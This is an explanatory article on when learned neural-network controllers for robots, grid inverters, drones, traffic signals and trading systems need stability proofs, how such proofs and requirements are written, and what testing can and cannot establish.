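# Stability proofs for learned controllers in infrastructure, robotics and automated trading: when they are needed, how they are made and what certifiers accept

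## Feedback loops, learned controllers and what stability means

Control engineering makes machines and processes hold a desired condition by repeatedly measuring and correcting them. A thermostat does this for a room, an autopilot for an aircraft, and the speed governors in power stations for the frequency of an electricity grid. For most of the field's history, an engineer wrote the rule that turns a measurement into a correction. In a learned controller, a neural network computes the correction instead. The network is a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, which a training program sets from data. Such networks can handle systems too complicated for hand-written rules, but nobody can tell from these numbers how the controlled system will behave. A stability proof answers part of that question by showing mathematically that the system returns to its intended condition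 after a disturbance and does not swing or drift ever further away.

### The loop

Cruise control in a car is a feedback loop. Engineers call the system under control, here the car on its road, the *plant*. The *state* is the set of numbers that determines what the plant will do next, given what acts on it. For a simple model of the car, the speed is enough. The *controller* reads the speed and sets the throttle. A digital controller takes a measurement, computes a command and holds that command until the next measurement. The time between measurements is the *sampling step*. The plant and controller form a *closed loop* because each acts on the other. The throttle changes the speed, and the new speed changes the next throttle command. An error in a closed loop therefore alters the controller's next measurement and can cause further errors, whereas a mistake by a program that sorts photographs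 affects only one photograph.

In symbols, write xₖ for the state at step k, uₖ for the command and wₖ for any disturbance, such as a hill. The plant follows xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) and the controller, which the machine-learning literature calls a *policy*, follows uₖ = π(xₖ). Putting the second formula into the first gives the closed loop:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, π(xₖ), wₖ)

In a simplified model of the car, x is its speed minus a set speed of 100 km/h. At each step k, the throttle changes the speed by uₖ and the road changes it by wₖ, so xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ + wₖ. The controller commands uₖ = −c·xₖ, where c, the *gain*, is the strength of the correction. On a flat road wₖ = 0, so each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − c. With c = 0.5, the deviation halves at every step. With c = 2, a car that starts at 101 km/h alternates between 101 and 99 km/h forever. With c = 2.5, the car overshoots the set speed at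 every step, and the deviation grows by half each time.

### Equilibrium and the kinds of stability

An *equilibrium* is a state xₑ where the closed loop stays if undisturbed: xₑ = f(xₑ, π(xₑ), 0). For the car it is the set speed. An equilibrium need not be stable. Quan (2026), in *A Paradigm Transition Bridging Control Theory and Machine Learning*, illustrates this with the classic picture of two balls, one at the bottom of a bowl and one on top of a hill. Both can rest where they are, but only the first returns after a slight push.

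The formal definitions make "slight" and "returns" exact. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give them in the form now common among researchers. An equilibrium is *stable* if small deviations stay small. More exactly, there is an increasing function α with α(0) = 0 such that, for every starting state x₀ close enough to xₑ and every later step k,

‖xₖ − xₑ‖ ≤ α(‖x₀ − xₑ‖)

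where the double bars mean distance. The car with c = 2 meets this condition, since its deviation never exceeds the initial one, although it never settles. *Asymptotic stability* demands more: small deviations stay small and also die out. The bound becomes β(‖x₀ − xₑ‖, k), where β grows with the initial deviation and shrinks to zero as k increases. With c = 0.5 the car satisfies it with β = 0.5ᵏ·|x₀|.

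Both definitions assume that nothing disturbs the loop after the start. Real roads have hills, and the model of a plant is never exact. *Input-to-state stability* covers this case: bounded disturbances cause bounded deviations. If W is the size of the largest disturbance so far, the requirement reads

‖xₖ − xₑ‖ ≤ β(‖x₀ − xₑ‖, k) + ρ(W)

with ρ another increasing function that is zero at zero. The first term fades with time and the second is the price of the disturbance. For the car with c = 0.5, ρ(W) = 2W. A hill that takes 1 km/h off the speed at every step leaves the car 2 km/h slow, and no slower than that however long the hill lasts.

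All of this can be true close to the equilibrium and false further out. A self-balancing scooter recovers from a small lean, but beyond some angle its motor is too weak to bring it upright. The *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the closed loop returns to the equilibrium, {x₀ : xₖ → xₑ as k → ∞}. The toy car returns from any speed because the model puts no limit on its engine. A real machine can count as stable even when this region is too small to be useful, so the size of the region matters as much as whether the machine is stable.

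### Stability is not safety

Stability concerns where the state ends up, while safety, as control engineers use the word, requires that the state never enter a forbidden set along the way. Quan's framework therefore lists the forbidden states separately from the desired ones.

Suppose the forbidden set is every speed above 103 km/h. With a gain of c = 1.5 and a starting speed of 92 km/h, the cruise control takes the car to 104, then 98, then 101, and the speed eventually settles at 100. This loop is asymptotically stable but unsafe, because the speed exceeds 103 before it settles. Raising the gain to 2.5 and adding a limiter that never lets a command take the speed outside 98 to 102 makes the loop safe but unstable. From 100.1 km/h, the swings grow until the car alternates between 98 and 102 indefinitely.

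Checking that the current state is allowed does not establish safety either. A car can be at a legal distance from the one ahead but going too fast to stop in time. Schoellig and colleagues explain that safety therefore requires a *forward invariant* set, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once it starts inside. If such a set contains no forbidden states, every run that starts in it is safe.

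### Falling energy

A marble rolling in a bowl speeds up and slows down, and its distance from the bottom rises and falls. Its total energy, potential plus kinetic, only decreases because of friction, so we can tell that the marble will come to rest at the bottom without calculating its path. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov turned this observation into a general method. A *Lyapunov function* is an energy-like function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along every trajectory in a stated region.

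The function need not be physical energy. For the toy car, V = x² works. With c = 0.5, V drops to a quarter of its value at each step. It does the same with c = 1.5, even though the speed then overshoots the target every time. With c = 2.5, V more than doubles at each step. Using V replaces a question about the distant future of infinitely many trajectories with a question about one step from each state in the region. Most of the work of a stability proof is finding a suitable V for a plant controlled by a neural network and checking that it falls everywhere it should.

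### Margins

A stability proof for a model may not hold if the real car is slightly heavier or its processor is slower, so engineers also ask how far a loop is from instability. The *gain margin* is the factor by which the strength of the correction can change before the loop becomes unstable. The toy car with c = 0.5 stops settling when c reaches 2, so its gain margin is 4. Delay reduces the gain margin. If the controller acts on the speed measured one step earlier, the loop settles only for c below 1, and the gain margin falls to 2.

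The *phase margin* measures how well a loop tolerates delay. One can treat the signals in a loop as sums of waves, and the phase of a wave is its position within its cycle, in degrees. A fixed delay of τ seconds shifts a wave of frequency ω (in radians per second) by ω·τ radians, so it shifts faster waves more. If a wave returns around the loop at its original amplitude but so late that the correction reinforces the error, the oscillation sustains itself. The phase margin is the extra phase shift that would bring the loop to that point.

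*An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) analyzes a plant with transfer function 1/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10) under a controller that multiplies the error by 25. A transfer function is the standard way to describe how a linear plant responds to each frequency. The loop tolerates a gain increase of up to 3.6 times and a phase shift of up to 29.1 degrees at 1.78 radians per second, which corresponds to a delay of about 0.29 seconds. The paper gives typical requirements as 6 decibels of gain (a factor of two) and 45 degrees of phase, so the example meets the gain requirement but not the phase requirement.

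A loop that passes both tests can still be fragile. Seiler and colleagues also construct a loop with 45 degrees of phase margin that tolerates gain factors from 0.2 to 2.1 but becomes unstable when gain and phase change slightly at the same time. They argue that hand-designed controllers rarely had enough adjustable parts to produce such a loop, but that automated optimisation over a rich class of controllers can; neural networks are among the richest classes in use. The classical margins also assume that the plant and controller are linear, and a neural network is nonlinear. Engineers therefore either compute margins for the network's linear approximation near the equilibrium or add gain and delay to a simulation until the loop fails.

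### How training produces a controller

A neural controller is a policy π with adjustable numbers θ, its *weights*. Two kinds of training set them.

In *imitation learning*, an expert first controls the plant while the plant's states and the expert's commands are recorded in pairs. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, training adjusts θ until the network's commands match the recorded ones as closely as possible on average. The expert may be a human operator. It may also be a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step, which is slow, and the network is then trained to produce similar commands faster.

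*Reinforcement learning* does without an expert. The designer writes a reward r(x, u), a score for each state and command, and the training program tries out commands, usually in a simulator, and adjusts θ to increase the expected total

E[ r(x₀, u₀) + γ·r(x₁, u₁) + γ²·r(x₂, u₂) + … ]

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Neither objective contains any of the definitions above. Schoellig and colleagues tabulate the closed-loop guarantees that come with each method, and their entry for reinforcement learning without a model of the plant is "none intrinsic". An average can also hide the event that matters. If 999 of 1,000 runs score 100 and the last one diverges and scores zero, the mean is still 99.9.

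Better training would not close the gap, because even an optimal controller can be unstable. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a linear plant, two state variables and a quadratic cost, for which the optimal controller can be calculated exactly. When the discount factor γ is between 0.02 and 0.12, that controller makes the closed loop unstable, although the plant is stable without it. The cost of the growing deviation comes late, when discounting reduces it to almost nothing. Practitioners usually choose γ much closer to 1, and stability is guaranteed for this class of problem once γ is close enough, so the example shows that instability is possible but not how common it is. How close γ must be depends on the plant. *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attaches the same condition to the stability of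 the optimal policy for nonlinear plants.

Song, Slotine and Pham (2022), in *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control*, found a milder form of the problem in a network they trained with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to move a peg until it touched a surface at a chosen point. The policy earned high rewards while it oscillated and drifted, by less than half a percent in testing, small enough to escape notice. They attribute the drift to the finite length of training runs. A network can earn its reward by holding the peg near the goal until the run ends, even if the true equilibrium of the loop lies elsewhere. They leave open how often this happens in practice. They also quote Rudolf Kalman, a founder of modern control theory, who complained in 1960 that engineers "tacitly and incorrectly" assumed optimal systems to be stable.

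Imitating an expert can cause the same problem in a different way. A small error by the learned controller moves the plant slightly off the expert's path, where the controller has less data and may make larger errors. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the plant is stable both on its own and under the expert. The proof uses two plants, each with an expert that would destabilise the other plant, and too few demonstrations for the learner to tell which plant it is controlling. Any smooth, deterministic network that imitates the demonstrations destabilises one of the two plants. Sending no command would keep either plant stable, but would not imitate the expert. In the paper's simulation of such a plant, sending no command did worse than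 the learned policies at first but better by the end.

This is a worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues also identify two ways to avoid it. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states limit the growth of errors, and policies that commit to several commands at a time also did so in their simulations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. Even with these remedies, a small copying error on the expert's data is not evidence of stability, so one still has to examine the closed loop itself.

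### Testing, verification, certification, conformity assessment

*Testing* runs the loop, in simulation or on hardware, from chosen starting states and under chosen disturbances. It can expose instability but cannot rule it out, because there are infinitely many states between the tested ones. *Formal verification* proves a statement about every state in a region, for a mathematical model of the plant and the controller. A program that does this is called a *verifier*. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading one, which returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

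Proof methods often require stronger conditions than stability itself does, so an "unknown" result is not evidence of instability. In the example by de Brusse and colleagues, the loop is stable for every discount factor above 0.12. One earlier published condition proves stability only for factors of 0.97 and above, while their new condition proves it from 0.30.

*Certification* is a written statement by an authority or another independent body, based on its examination of evidence, that a product meets a given rule or standard. Research papers also call a Lyapunov function a "certificate" and a proved bound "certified", even though no authority has examined either. *Conformity assessment* is the procedure by which a maker or an outside body shows that a product meets the legal requirements. Depending on the product and the sector, the law may accept the maker's own declaration or require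 a certificate from an outside body. A controller can pass on test results alone if the applicable rule requires nothing more. Where the law requires approval, even a complete stability proof does not remove the need for it.

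## Deciding whether a loop needs a stability proof

A stability proof requires a mathematical model of the plant, specialist work and a network that a verifier can analyze. Some loops can run safely with a safeguard that takes less work. Whether a loop justifies a proof depends on what the proof can establish that tests cannot, and on what happens to the plant when the controller fails.

### The case for requiring a proof

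Researchers who develop verification methods argue most firmly that safety-critical controllers need formal guarantees. Li and colleagues write that safety-critical uses in autonomous driving, robotics and power systems need guarantees that "cannot be obtained through empirical testing alone". In *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) call stability a "fundamental safety constraint" and describe formal certification as a basic challenge in putting learned controllers in self-driving cars or healthcare devices. Lujie Yang, who co-led work on another proof method, says in MIT's *Creating and verifying stable AI-controlled systems in a rigorous and flexible way* (2024) that the networks behind humanoid and dog-like robots "lack the formal guarantees that are crucial for safety-critical systems". Jabbour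 and Janapa Reddi (2024), in *Generative AI Agents in Autonomous Machines*, survey applications rather than propose a proof method. They list the lack of formal guarantees among the problems that arise when generative models, the technology behind chatbots, control physical machines.

Through feedback, small errors can carry the plant into states that the training data barely cover. Schoellig and colleagues call this a key challenge for reinforcement learning from a fixed set of recordings, where the training program cannot try a command and see the result. Testers may not think to start a run in such states, but a proof includes all those within its region.

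University researchers made all these statements, and most of these researchers also develop the proof methods they recommend. Their wording also varies. Li and colleagues, for example, call formal verification "highly desirable" in their summary but treat it as necessary in their introduction. Neither description is legally binding. The authorities responsible for power grids, robots, aircraft and trading set their own requirements, which differ widely.

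### What testing can establish

If failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run that a controller with rate λ would have only a 5% chance of completing. That means e^(−λT) = 0.05, or T ≈ 3/λ. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, T is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Even 10,000 machines would have to run for about 34 years without a single failure among them.

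The one-in-a-billion figure comes from aviation, where it applies to catastrophic failure conditions in civil transport aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, call it probably the most frequently quoted requirement of this kind. Even if a system meets this requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The aviation requirement excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini consider that exemption unreasonable wherever engineers quantify the other risks.

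*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, is the classic account of the testing problem. In their example, a system may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is ten billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. They would need to wait for three failures, or 342 years on average, to have only a few percent risk of rejecting a good system and a similar risk of accepting one that is ten times worse.

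Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They show that, for an observer with no earlier opinion, a system that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving a further t hours. A controller that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000.

Finding and repairing faults does not shorten the required testing time enough. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing takes another long failure-free run. This matters especially for neural networks, because retraining can change every weight at once.

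Training several networks and letting them vote may not be a remedy either, because networks that learn from the same data are likely to share its gaps. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Slow systems are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that testers could expect to find a fault at the 10⁻⁹ level within 1.3 years. With one input a month, the time falls to 16 days. Their calculation treats each input as an independent trial, which is wrong for a feedback loop because each command affects later measurements. Testers of a slow controller therefore have to simulate whole runs, which takes longer but may still be feasible.

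Simulation can speed up the testing of fast loops as well. A computer cluster that simulates a million hours of operation every hour would take about four months to simulate three billion. But the result is the failure rate in the simulator, which may leave out the gust or worn bearing that causes a real failure.

For modest targets, ordinary testing is enough. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 failure-free hours, which a hundred machines can complete in under two weeks. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He therefore expects standards not to require such measurements, but warns that a company that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. IEC 61508, the general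 international standard for electronic safety systems, does recommend statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends it at the strictest safety level but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### The case against requiring one

Littlewood and Strigini give two reasons why a proof does not make up for the missing billion hours. First, a person or the software that produced the proof can make a mistake, and someone who discovers it still does not know whether the system fails often or almost never. They believe better tools can reduce this risk. The second, more fundamental problem is that a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and the real product may differ from that description. Butler and Finelli add that no experiment can confirm that formal verification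 produces ultra-reliable software, so anyone who chooses it for that purpose relies on reasoning or extrapolation.

A false assumption can make a proof worthless even if the mathematics is correct. Ansaripour and colleagues describe earlier methods which proved that a controller brings a randomly disturbed plant into a target region, such as the states where a pendulum is nearly upright, but assumed that the plant never leaves the region again. A small push is enough to violate that assumption. Their own method allows the plant to leave and proves that it eventually returns for good with probability 1, but it still requires knowing the probability distribution of the pushes.

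In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such problem. A neural controller may be a better candidate than the software they had in mind. In ordinary programs, a tiny change in input can change the output completely, so a successful test provides little evidence about nearby inputs. As Ansaripour and colleagues point out, networks built from the standard components are *Lipschitz continuous*, which means their output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input. A bound on this multiple makes it possible to draw conclusions about the states between the tested ones.

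So far, though, such proofs have covered fairly simple plants. In 2024 Yang's team demonstrated its method on simulations of a drone moving in two dimensions, an inverted pendulum and a vehicle following a path. The team left wind gusts and other disturbances, which a real drone meets on every flight, to future work.

A correct proof about an accurate model can also establish the wrong property. The cruise control with a gain of 1.5 was asymptotically stable and still exceeded its speed limit. If the danger lies in crossing a limit, a monitor that tracks the plant and overrides the network in time may protect people better than a stability proof. Schoellig and colleagues note that safety filters, which are monitors of this kind, work independently of the controller whose commands they check. A filter can therefore be used even when the network is too complicated for any verifier.

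A monitor makes testing easier too. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish systems that control a hazard all the time, for which failures per hour matter, from protection systems that act only when something else has gone wrong, for which the chance of failure on each demand matters. Suppose a learned controller fails once in 10,000 hours and its monitor misses one such failure in 10,000. Together they let through one failure in 100 million hours. Testing them together to that level would take 300 million hours, but testing them separately takes about 30,000 hours for the controller and 30,000 staged emergencies for the monitor. This calculation is valid only if the staged emergencies resemble those the controller causes in operation. A monitor that relies on the same faulty sensor as the controller may miss all of the real ones.

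Finally, the alternative to a learned controller may be more dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, which was only a proposal when they wrote. They argue that human failures in surgery are common enough that a moderately dependable robot could often reduce the risk. Requiring a stability proof in such a field could keep the safer option out of use.

### Four screening questions

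In the lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (1989), a control engineer with long experience at Honeywell, saw merit in both sides of this dispute. He warned his colleagues against worshipping abstract mathematics at the expense of its physical consequences, but he also argued that unstable plants deserve special care. The printed version (Stein, 2003) illustrates the danger with the Gripen fighter prototype that crashed on landing in 1989 and the Chernobyl reactor. Stein observes that most of the dangerous applications of control involve plants that are unstable without control and diverge too fast for a person to manage. A project team can ask four questions before committing to a proof, and the first two come from this observation.

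*Is the plant unstable without control?* An unheated room settles at some temperature, but a broomstick balanced on a hand falls over once the hand stops moving. If a learned controller makes a stable plant oscillate, switching the controller off ends the problem, whereas doing so with an unstable plant causes an accident. Stein adds that a loop with an unstable plant is only stable locally, so a proof must also establish the size of the region of attraction.

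*Does the plant fail faster than a person or a backup can act?* Stein calculates how fast a broomstick balanced on end falls over. If all its mass is at the top, a small lean grows over time t in proportion to e^(pt), where p = √(g/L), g is the acceleration of gravity and L is the length of the stick. The lean of a one-metre stick doubles every 0.22 seconds, and that of a ten-centimetre stick every 0.07 seconds.

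Every controller also has an *available bandwidth* Ω, the highest frequency at which it can still influence the plant in a predictable way. Stein puts it at 10 to 15 radians per second for a person. A law discovered by Hendrik Bode, a pioneer of feedback theory, then limits what any controller can achieve: if it suppresses disturbances at some frequencies, it must amplify them at others, and more so when the plant is unstable. For the stick, the loop must amplify disturbances at some frequency by a factor of at least about

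e^(πp/Ω)

With Ω = 12, this factor is 2.3 for the one-metre stick and 13 for the ten-centimetre stick. When the factor is as large as 13, even small flaws in the controller make the loop unstable, which is why people cannot balance short sticks. Training cannot remove the limit, since it applies to every controller with the same bandwidth. Before training a network, a team can therefore compare p with the reaction time of a planned backup. If the deviation doubles several times while the backup takes over, the plant may already be outside the backup's region of attraction.

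*Is there a safe state to fall back to?* A factory machine can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot. The fallback must also remain safe when many copies of the same controller use it at once.

*Is there a good enough model for a proof?* No model is exact, so a proof has to treat the difference between the model and the plant as a disturbance with a known bound, and engineers need measurements to defend that bound. For a pendulum, the laws of mechanics supply most of the model, and measurements only have to cover effects such as friction and wear. No comparable laws describe how drivers or traders behave.

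Together, the answers suggest one of three measures: a proof, a monitor or fixed limits on what the controller may command. A plant that is unstable, fails quickly and has no safe state needs a proof. If nobody has an adequate model of such a plant, a learned controller should not control it. A monitor can suffice if the plant fails slowly enough for a handover or can reach a safe state. It requires a less complete model than a proof does, but its designers must still be able to tell when a handover would come too late. Limits require the least knowledge of the plant. They cannot make a loop stable, but they can restrict the harm an unstable one does.

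### The questions applied to six loops

The table applies the questions to typical designs. The entries are engineering judgements, and an unusual design can change them.

| Loop | Unstable without control? | Too fast for a person or backup? | Safe state? | Adequate model? | What to seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing robot | Yes | Too fast for a person; an automatic backup may be quick enough | Only a controlled fall or crouch | Good on wheels, weaker for feet that strike the ground | Proof for the balance loop |
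| Grid inverter | Usually not, but its controller and the grid can destabilise each other | Too fast for a person | Disconnection, unless many units disconnect together | Good for the inverter, uncertain for the grid | Proof for a stated range of grid conditions, plus a monitor |
| Data-centre cooling | No, but the servers overheat without it | Usually not | Conventional cooling control | Approximate | Monitor, plus limits on temperature settings |
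| Traffic signals | No, but queues grow when demand is high | No | A fixed timetable of signals | Approximate for flows, poor for individual drivers | Limits |
| Drone autopilot | Yes, for drones with several rotors | Too fast for most people | None in the air without a second autopilot | Good in calm air, weaker in gusts | Proof for the loop that keeps the drone level, or a monitor with a trusted autopilot |
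| Market-making algorithm | No clear equilibrium | Too fast for a person | Cancelling all orders, though holdings remain | No | Limits |

Whether a loop needs a stability proof depends on the harm that instability could cause, as well as on whether the loop can become unstable. A toy robot that topples onto a carpet needs no proof, because its fall harms nobody. A robot of human size and weight that works among people needs much better evidence of stability, even if the same equations describe both.

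Whether a loop needs a stability proof depends as much on the network's task as on the machine. If a network chooses a drone's route while a conventional autopilot keeps the drone level, the system the network controls is already stable, and a monitor for speed, height and distance to obstacles can be enough. A network that sets the motor speeds has to keep the drone level itself. If it fails, a second autopilot must recover a drone that is already tipping over, and someone has to show which states the second autopilot can recover from. Similarly, in a cooling system, a network that only sends temperature targets to conventional controllers can do less damage than one that operates the pumps and valves directly, and operators have more time to notice its mistakes.

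A grid inverter converts direct current from solar panels or batteries into alternating current. When one inverter disconnects, it protects itself and has little effect on the grid. If thousands run the same neural network and disconnect in the same second, the grid suddenly loses power it needs. Disconnecting is therefore safe for one unit but can endanger the whole system, which strengthens the case for a proof. However, electrical conditions at the inverter's terminals vary with place and time, so a proof for one set of conditions is of little use. The engineers must choose a range of conditions for the proof to cover and show that the real grid stays within it.

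For traffic signals, stability means that queues do not grow without limit. No controller can achieve this when more cars arrive than a junction can handle, so a proof would have to assume that arrivals stay below capacity. The most dangerous failure, showing green to two crossing streams of traffic at once, is a safety problem rather than a stability problem. A fixed rule that blocks this combination prevents it without any analysis of the network. A minimum green time and a maximum red time keep the remaining errors tolerable until staff switch to the fixed timetable.

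A market-making algorithm offers to buy and sell the same asset and earns the difference between the two prices. Although its failures can be very expensive, the case for relying on limits is that nobody can produce a meaningful stability proof. Other traders react to the algorithm's orders and change their own methods, so no measurement puts a lasting bound on the error of a model of their behaviour. Caps on order size, total holdings and losses do not depend on such a model. Cancelling every order stops further trading but leaves the firm with whatever it has already bought or sold, so the cap on holdings has to be low enough for the firm to survive a sharp price move after the algorithm has stopped.

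## Writing the stability requirement

Before attempting a proof, a team has to write down what it should establish. The requirement "The controller shall be stable" cannot be checked. It refers only to the controller, although stability is a property of the closed loop, and it omits the state to which the loop should return, the starting states, the disturbances and the time allowed. Two engineers can fill these gaps differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same machine.

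NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist for engineering projects, warns against unverifiable terms such as "robust", "safe" and "adequate". "Stable" is not on its list, but it is also unverifiable on its own. The checklist calls for a written statement of every assumption, tolerances and timing, and a means of verifying compliance.

### A loop that passes its tests

Suppose a small device balances on a wheel, and x is its lean in degrees. In a simplified model, xₖ₊₁ = 1.2xₖ + uₖ, so without control the lean grows by a fifth at every step. A trained network computes u = −0.9x. The motor cannot correct more than 1 degree per step, so the actual command is −0.9x clipped to between −1 and 1.

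Clipping has no effect until the lean reaches 1/0.9, or about 1.11 degrees, in either direction. Below that, the next lean is 1.2x − 0.9x = 0.3x, and the device recovers quickly. Above it, for a positive lean, the next lean is 1.2x − 1, which is smaller than x only if 0.2x < 1, or x < 5. At exactly 5 degrees, the motor's full effort cancels the growth and the lean stays where it is. A lean of 5.1 degrees becomes 5.12, then 5.144, and grows without limit. The same happens for negative leans, so the region of attraction is |x| < 5.

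If testers release the device from a hundred different leans of up to 3 degrees, it recovers every time. From 3 degrees, for example, the lean falls to 2.6, 2.12, 1.54, 0.85 and then 0.26 degrees. The testers learn nothing from these trials about the limit at 5 degrees.

A calculation that leaves out the clipping would be even more misleading than the tests, because it applies the formula 0.3x everywhere and so appears to prove that the device recovers from any lean. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes one precaution, which is to build the clipping into the network so that its commands can never exceed the limit.

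More training would not raise the limit either, because above 5 degrees the motor cannot reduce the lean even at full output. Stein calls such loops only locally stable for this reason.

An uneven floor can add a disturbance wₖ of up to 0.5 degrees at each step. In the worst case, it always pushes in the direction of the lean. Where the command is clipped, the next lean is then 1.2x − 1 + 0.5, which is smaller than x only below 2.5 degrees. Near the upright position, the next lean is 0.3x + 0.5, so a constant push holds the device where x = 0.3x + 0.5, at about 0.71 degrees. From any start with |x| < 2.5, the lean therefore settles within about 0.71 degrees of zero for any disturbances within the bound.

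A start at 3 degrees, which passed every test on a level floor, is now outside the usable region. Under a constant push of 0.5, the lean goes to 3.1, 3.22 and 3.36 and keeps growing. Adding random disturbances to the tests would hardly help. With each disturbance drawn independently and evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, fewer than 3 in 100,000 runs from 3 degrees diverge, because divergence takes a long series of pushes in one direction, which is very unlikely in random draws but normal on a sloping floor.

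### From the numbers to a written requirement

For this device, the requirement could read:

1. From every lean between −2 and 2 degrees, and under every sequence of disturbances of up to 0.5 degrees per step, the closed loop shall bring the lean to within 0.75 degrees of upright in at most 10 steps and keep it there.
2. Under the same conditions, the lean shall never exceed 2 degrees in either direction.
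3. Without disturbances, the closed loop shall at least halve any lean of up to 1 degree at every step.

The assumptions should be listed with the requirement: the lean follows xₖ₊₁ = 1.2xₖ + uₖ + wₖ, the motor accepts commands from −1 to 1, and the controller measures the lean without error every 20 milliseconds and acts immediately.

Anyone can now check the loop against the requirement. Under item 1, the worst case is a lean of 2 degrees with a constant push, and the lean shrinks to 0.74 degrees after eight steps. Under item 2, a lean of 2 degrees can become at most 1.9 degrees at the next step, and smaller leans also stay below 2. Item 3 holds because the loop multiplies leans of up to 1 degree by 0.3. This example is small enough to prove by hand, but a network with thousands of weights needs a verifier.

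The *target* in this example is a single number, zero. With several state variables, the requirement also needs a measure of distance, which Quan lists as a separate part of the problem. One degree of lean and one degree per second of rotation cannot be compared until someone decides how much each matters.

The requirement has to state the *starting region* because a system can be called "stable" however small that region is. The right region depends on how people use the device, for example on how far a shove can make it lean. Stein asks engineers to verify that the worst upsets leave the system inside its region of attraction. The required region should also stay clear of the edge of the region of attraction, where recovery is slow. Starting from 2.49 degrees under a constant push, the device takes 30 steps to come within 0.75 degrees of upright.

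The *disturbance bound* has to cover model error as well as disturbances from the floor. If the team allows 0.2 degrees per step for model error, only 0.3 remains for the floor.

The *rate of return* sets a deadline. Without one, a device that takes an hour to straighten up would pass.

*Sampling and delay* matter because the plant keeps moving between commands. If a busy processor updated the command only at every third step, each update would multiply small leans by about −1.5, and the loop would never settle. Stein reports that the computers in the experimental X-29 aircraft sampled 80 times a second, which let them handle signals faithfully only up to 30 or 40 radians per second. Some controllers have no fixed sampling step. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents neural controllers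 that update only when a triggering rule requires it, and estimates the region of attraction under that rule. For such a controller, the requirement should include the triggering rule or the longest permitted gap between updates.

*Plant parameters* need a range. The factor 1.2 depends on the load the device carries, so a real requirement would give its lowest and highest values.

*Actuator limits* restrict how fast a control input can change as well as how large it can be. Stein simulated the X-29 with a limit on how fast its control surfaces could move. The simulated aircraft followed small commands but diverged when the commands were slightly larger. Press reports attributed the Gripen crash to the same kind of limit.

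NASA's checklist also advises specifying what the product must do, not how. The requirement therefore omits the formula −0.9x, so the team can check a retrained network against the same text. The team should also base the numbers on what users need rather than on what the current controller achieves. If users need recovery from 3 degrees under the same disturbances, the requirement must include that, even though the present device would fail.

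Writing the requirement first can prevent a useless training run. The largest region that any controller can achieve for this plant is the motor's limit minus the disturbance, divided by the growth per degree of lean, or (1 − 0.5)/0.2 = 2.5 degrees. Recovery from 3 degrees therefore needs a motor that can correct more than 1.1 degrees per step.

A verifier may be unable to determine whether a controller meets even a precisely worded requirement. Deciding asymptotic stability is in general NP-hard even for a network with a single neuron (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025, *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*), so no known method is fast in every case. The team should agree in advance what to do if the verifier returns "unknown", for example whether the team may split the region into smaller pieces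 or must retrain the network.

### Matching the notion to the plant

Item 3 is asymptotic stability with a stated region and rate, which suits a plant that should return to a *set-point*, a fixed desired value, after an occasional disturbance. Items 1 and 2 express input-to-state stability in numbers, which suits a plant under *constant disturbance*. For example, no controller could meet a requirement that the lean return to exactly zero on an uneven floor. Some plants need a different notion of stability because they have no resting state or because their behaviour is partly random.

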